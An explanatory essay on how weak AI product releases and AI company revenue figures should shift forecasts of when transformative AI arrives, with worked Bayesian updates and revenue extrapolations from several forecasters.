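In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation about AI that helps to build better AI, Patel (2026) maintained his earlier view of ordinary work, saying that current systems were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He expected narrow skill at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and he expected the resulting systems to be generally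 capable, as people are.

Patel attributed this change to evidence from mathematics and from AI companies' own research. In December he had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue by August 2026. He did not cite revenue as a reason for the change, even though by his earlier reasoning such fast growth was a sign that the models were becoming more useful. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) places Patel's change among several that followed METR's report and complains that people should have made many of these updates months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. Sales figures are a poor measure of that pace, because the companies' own researchers don't pay for the AI they use.

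## How far a weak release should move a timeline forecast

A forecaster who wants to learn from sales should weigh a weak release mainly by how much more common such failures would be if transformative AI were far away than if it were near. How badly the release sold matters less.

### The updating rule

Suppose a forecaster considers two cases. Under short timelines, AI will be able to do most economically valuable work within ten years. Under long timelines, it will take longer. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any new observation:

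odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a weak release under short timelines divided by its probability under long timelines. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and expects a frontier release to sell weakly 30% of the time under short timelines and 40% of the time under long ones, which gives a ratio of 0.75. After a weak release, the odds of short timelines fall to 0.75 to 1, and their probability falls from 50% to about 43%.

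If 30 out of 100 worlds with short timelines have a weak release, and 40 out of 100 with long timelines do, then 30 of the 70 worlds with a weak release have short timelines. Seeing a weak release therefore lowers the probability of short timelines from 50% to 43%. If "short" means five years and "long" means 25, the average wait rises from 15 years to about 16.4.

The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their size. If weak releases were much rarer, with probabilities of 3% and 4%, belief would still fall to 43%. A spectacular failure that nobody expected is therefore not necessarily strong evidence.

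The rule applies to successes too. With the same numbers, a release sells well 70% of the time under short timelines and 60% under long ones, so a success should raise belief in short timelines from 50% to 54%. Someone who lengthens their timeline after every weak release but doesn't shorten it after every success will drift towards long timelines even if the overall record favours short ones.

### How the diagnosis changes the update

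A forecaster who knows why a release sold badly can do better than using a single ratio for all misses. The table splits the same 30% and 40% among four causes. The numbers are illustrative, and the example omits slow integration and chip shortages for simplicity.

| Main cause of the miss | Probability under short timelines | Probability under long timelines | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
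|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 9% | 10% | 47% |
| Unreliability | 8% | 10% | 44% |
| A better rival | 9% | 8% | 53% |
| Missing capability | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| Cause unknown | 30% | 40% | 43% |

Weak sales caused by a high price are almost no evidence about timelines, because companies will sometimes sell models that cost too much to run however close transformative AI is. Unreliable products are a little more common if timelines are long and the last errors take many years to remove, but an unreliable agent may also be only a year away from a good one. Losing sales to a better rival is slight evidence for short timelines, because companies overtake each other more often when progress is fast. If competition from Anthropic explains OpenAI's flat autumn better than GPT-6.2's own shortcomings do, it is no reason to expect transformative AI later.

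A weak release should move a timeline forecast by far the most when uptake is low because the model isn't capable enough. If buyers can afford a model, give it a fair trial on real work and find that it can't do the job, that is evidence for a longer timeline, because such failures should be much more common if advanced AI is decades away than if it is close.

The evidence often rules out some causes but not others. Price, for example, is a poor explanation for ChatGPT agent's decline. An analyst who also ruled out rivals, but couldn't tell unreliability from missing capability, would add the rows for those last two causes. Their combined probability is 12% under short timelines and 22% under long ones, so the analyst's belief in short timelines would fall to 35%.

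This method leaves room for bias. People who expect transformative AI soon can blame every weak release on price or a competitor, while sceptics can attribute every one to a lack of capability. Forecasters can reduce this bias by writing down the probabilities before they look at the sales figures and by requiring equally good evidence for each explanation.

### Several misses with one cause

Five weak releases would be much stronger evidence than one if they were independent. The forecaster would then multiply the odds of short timelines by 0.75 for each one, and the probability would fall from 50% to 19%.

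OpenAI's five releases were not independent. Operator and ChatGPT agent, for example, shared much of their technology. Suppose that after one miss, the same shortage of chips or the same sales operation makes each further miss 80% likely under short timelines and 82% likely under long ones. Each of the next four misses then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, and together they lower the probability of short timelines only from 43% to 40%. If one cause guaranteed that all five releases would fail together, the last four misses would provide no further evidence about timelines.

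Weak releases at five companies with different models, prices and customers would justify a larger change to the forecast than a single weak release. Even then, they could share a cause, such as a recession that made customers cut spending.

### From $20 billion to $2 trillion

Some forecasters use revenue more directly, by extending its growth to a level that would imply very capable AI. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a simple version of this calculation for the automation of all remote work, meaning work that people can do entirely by computer. AI companies had annualized revenue of about $20 billion, and it was tripling every year. He valued full automation of remote work at about $20 trillion a year and assumed that AI companies would keep 10% of that, or $2 trillion. The time to get there is:

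years = log(target revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Revenue has to grow 100-fold, which takes 4.2 years at a factor of three, so Greenblatt's extrapolation reached $2 trillion in late 2029. The table shows how two kinds of bad news would change it:

| Path of revenue | Years to reach $2 trillion |
|---|---|
| Triples every year | 4.2 |
| Stays flat for six months, then triples every year | 4.7 |
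| Doubles every year | 6.6 |

If growth stops for half a year and then returns to its old rate, that adds half a year to the forecast. A lasting fall from tripling to doubling adds almost two and a half years. A weak release therefore matters to this forecast mainly if it is an early sign of a lasting slowdown, and one company's weak release is poor evidence of that while its rivals are growing quickly.

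Changing the revenue target moves the date by only months. If AI companies kept 5% of the value instead of 10%, they would reach the lower target about seven months earlier, and if they kept 20%, they would reach the higher one about seven months later. Greenblatt didn't treat the result as a forecast. He gave about a 30% chance that revenue would keep up with the exponential trend until it reached $2 trillion, and concluded that timelines under four years looked "quite plausible" but not more likely than not.

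The same calculation gives an earlier date with newer figures. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $131 billion at the end of October 2026 and needed to grow another 15-fold. That takes until spring 2029 if revenue triples each year and until autumn 2030 if it doubles, so the same slowdown would now add less than a year and a half.

October's growth of 8% amounts to about 2.6 times a year. That is slower than tripling, but one month is too short to establish a new trend.

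### How quickly growth slows

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) reaches a much later date from a similar starting point. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, preferred to use the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, because Nvidia publishes audited accounts and sells to the whole industry. He estimated the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same annual rate.

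He thought this growth rate would fall. Nvidia had been adding roughly the same amount of revenue every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He also cited internet companies, whose revenue doubled ten times in the 1990s and at most twice more, after inflation, in the 25 years since. In his preferred path, the growth rate fell by about 30% each time revenue doubled, and his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

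A small calculation shows how much depends on that 30%. Suppose revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year, which is close to Erdil's starting point:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% | 127 |

In the table, a fall of 10% with each doubling gives a wait of about ten years for full automation, and a fall of about 25% gives two decades. This suggests that the exact figure matters, although Erdil wrote that it doesn't because allowing for any slowdown would put full automation decades away. A forecaster who raises the figure from 10% to 20% after a weak release adds five years to the forecast, ten times as much as adding a flat half-year.

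Nvidia's revenue is also an odd measure of what AI can do. A forum commenter on Erdil's essay objected that revenue measures the resources that go into AI, not what AI produces. If AI companies buy chips because they expect transformative AI soon, extrapolating Nvidia's sales partly repeats its customers' forecasts. Sales at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic better reflect what users think the technology is worth.

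### Anthropic's trend and the argument over it

In early 2026 Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much more aggressive extrapolation, which he took seriously but did not fully endorse. Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, it would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Larsen expected the leading AI company's annual revenue to be between those two figures when AGI arrived, so the trend implied AGI between those dates. He defined AGI as AI so useful that removing it would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would.

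Critics doubted both halves of the argument. One pointed out that Walmart earned $700 billion a year without being close to AGI. Another compared the forecast to extrapolating a puppy's growth until it was larger than any real dog. Larsen replied that puppies reliably stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. If Anthropic can only reach $10 trillion by building AGI, a forecast that it will reach $10 trillion already assumes AGI and can't be separate evidence for it. But the three years of tenfold growth that have already happened are some evidence about how quickly the models are becoming useful.

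Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Larsen's, objected that Anthropic could not buy chips fast enough. If its computing power only triples in a year, it must earn more than three times as much from each chip for its revenue to grow tenfold. Erdil had found that revenue per chip across the industry had stayed at around $10,000 a year since ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo said this had surprised him but stood by the objection.

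Kokotajlo had already given revenue extrapolation some weight. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published on 30 December 2025, the group projected that revenue would grow 4.1-fold a year, from about $20 billion to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo trusted this projection less than the group's own model, which extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. A reader asked why, since revenue is harder to game and has a clearer endpoint.

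Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland replied that start-ups' growth usually slows sharply as they get larger. No start-up's revenue has grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster who relied only on past start-ups would conclude that AGI will never arrive. To argue that AI companies will be different, the forecaster has to explain why their products will keep improving, which means forecasting capability directly. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but he thought revenue was not much worse than task length and wanted to use a mixture of the two.

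Another participant suggested looking for unusually persistent growth, such as a company that still more than doubles its revenue each year at around $100 billion. For comparison, a comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes an analysis of fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half with each doubling once they had passed $50 million. If Anthropic's growth had slowed by a third with each doubling, it would have needed about 17 months to get from $10 billion to $80 billion, but it took about ten.

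At the end of October, Anthropic was at $81 billion, ahead of the roughly $68 billion implied by Larsen's trend. But its growth of 14% that month amounts to just under fivefold a year, half the pace the trend needs. At that rate, Anthropic would pass $100 billion around the end of 2026 and $1 trillion in the middle of 2028, later than the trend's date of the end of 2027.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was regularly using revenue to forecast timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used it alongside task length and coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability. A forecaster can therefore predict capability first and use it to predict revenue, which partly answers Lifland's objection.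 The forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift. They assumed that revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year because they expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon.

### What high and low revenue imply

All these extrapolations assume that very capable AI and very high revenue go together. High capability implies high revenue more reliably than the reverse. AI that could do nearly any job would, as Patel argued, soon bring in trillions of dollars, but a company could also reach trillions with less capable AI if it had enough time. One defender of Larsen's argument conceded that systems only slightly better than today's might bring in $10 trillion a year after spreading through the economy for a decade. He therefore limited the claim to the next few years, which would be too short to rebuild every industry around a limited tool.

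Suppose, for illustration, that the industry would have a 90% chance of earning more than $2 trillion a year if AI that could do most valuable work had been on sale for two years, and a 20% chance otherwise. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that such AI exists would become 82% confident after seeing revenue above $2 trillion. Revenue below $2 trillion would lower that confidence from 50% to 11%, which is a larger change.

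A single release's poor sales are weaker evidence for a longer timeline than years of low revenue across the industry, because one product can sell poorly for many reasons. A high price or a better rival can ruin one product's sales, but neither can easily keep a whole industry's revenue low for years if the technology can do most jobs.

Low industry revenue is also evidence about the present rather than the future. Even if Patel was right that no AI on sale in 2025 could replace most office workers, low revenue that year was compatible with such AI arriving in 2028 or 2048. To choose between those dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast models are improving, and can't learn that from revenue at a single point in time.

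### Remembered failures and unreleased models

A forecaster who judges AI progress from well-known failures also needs to know the total number of releases. People remember GPT-4.5 because it was large, expensive and eagerly awaited, but few remember a mid-priced model that sold about as well as its maker had hoped. Companies also have no reason to announce that a minor product has flopped, so a list of remembered failures will reflect publicity as well as sales.

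Leaving out the total number of releases can reverse the conclusion. If AI companies put out 20 frontier releases in a period, the earlier probabilities imply six misses under short timelines and eight under long ones. If only five releases missed, fewer than either case predicts, and all 20 results were independent, the probability of short timelines should rise from 50% to 71%. Independence is unrealistic, as before, but a forecaster who counted only the five misses would have lowered that probability when it should have risen.

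Another bias comes from models that customers can't buy. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made their coding about four times as fast. During those weeks the model could affect Anthropic's research without attracting any outside customers.

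A constant delay between building a model and releasing it does little harm to a forecast. If better models cause revenue to triple each year, a six-week delay makes revenue about 12% lower but leaves the growth rate the same. If companies began to hold models back for six months, revenue would be 42% lower than without a delay. Revenue growth would slow while the delay was getting longer, even if progress inside the companies had not slowed, and an outsider could mistake this for AI running into limits.

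The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of its chips that a company uses to serve customers. If a company moves chips from customers to research, it may sell less this year and have a better model next year. OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4.5 partly to build future models, and to that extent the withdrawal was, if anything, a reason to expect faster progress.

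### How forecasts from revenue have fared

Most forecasts of AI revenue for 2026 were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. He reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme when it came out in April 2025, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

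Todd's own forecast was an exception. He had predicted $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026, and he thought this might prove too high, though it was within his range of uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have to grow by more than 70% in the last two months of the year to reach it.

Forecasts of capability had a similar record in 2026 but a better one in 2025. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for a cybersecurity test was clearly too low, at 62% against a result of 82%. Many of the large errors reflect a single acceleration that forecasters failed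 to foresee, so, like OpenAI's misses, they are not independent.

Someone who lengthened their timelines because of the commercial disappointments of 2025 would have had to reverse course within months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a useful comparison, although the group had lengthened its timelines mainly because of changes to its model. The table gives its forecasters' median dates for an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code:

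| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster progress on coding tasks. It also noted that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. The main reason was METR's report on the pace of research inside Anthropic.

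In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in, so anyone who settled on a slower forecast at the end of 2025 was working from incomplete results.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, advised against updating on one disappointing model. In a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers that anyone GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not have understood it. Their theory is about slow adoption, so a model that disappoints its first users does not test it.

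How much a forecaster had to reverse depended on how they had treated the misses. Kokotajlo proposed a test in December 2025, before the results were known. If AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, he would count that in favour of shorter timelines, and if it only doubled or did worse, in favour of longer ones. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already grown fourfold by the end of September. Suppose such growth was 40% likely under short timelines and 15% likely under long ones. The table follows four people who all started 2025 at 50% and then saw GPT-4.5, Operator and ChatGPT agent disappoint:

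| How they treated the three misses | Belief in short timelines at the end of 2025 | After the revenue growth of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 50% | 73% |
| As a single miss with an unknown cause | 43% | 67% |
| As three independent misses | 30% | 53% |
| As three independent failures of capability | 4% | 9% |

The person who counted the three misses as one piece of evidence ended up only six points below the person who ignored them. The person who counted them as three separate failures of capability would need three more surprises as large as the 2026 growth to get back above 50%. Three product launches at one company could not justify 96% confidence in long timelines, though long timelines may still prove correct, since nobody yet knows when AI will be able to do most valuable work.
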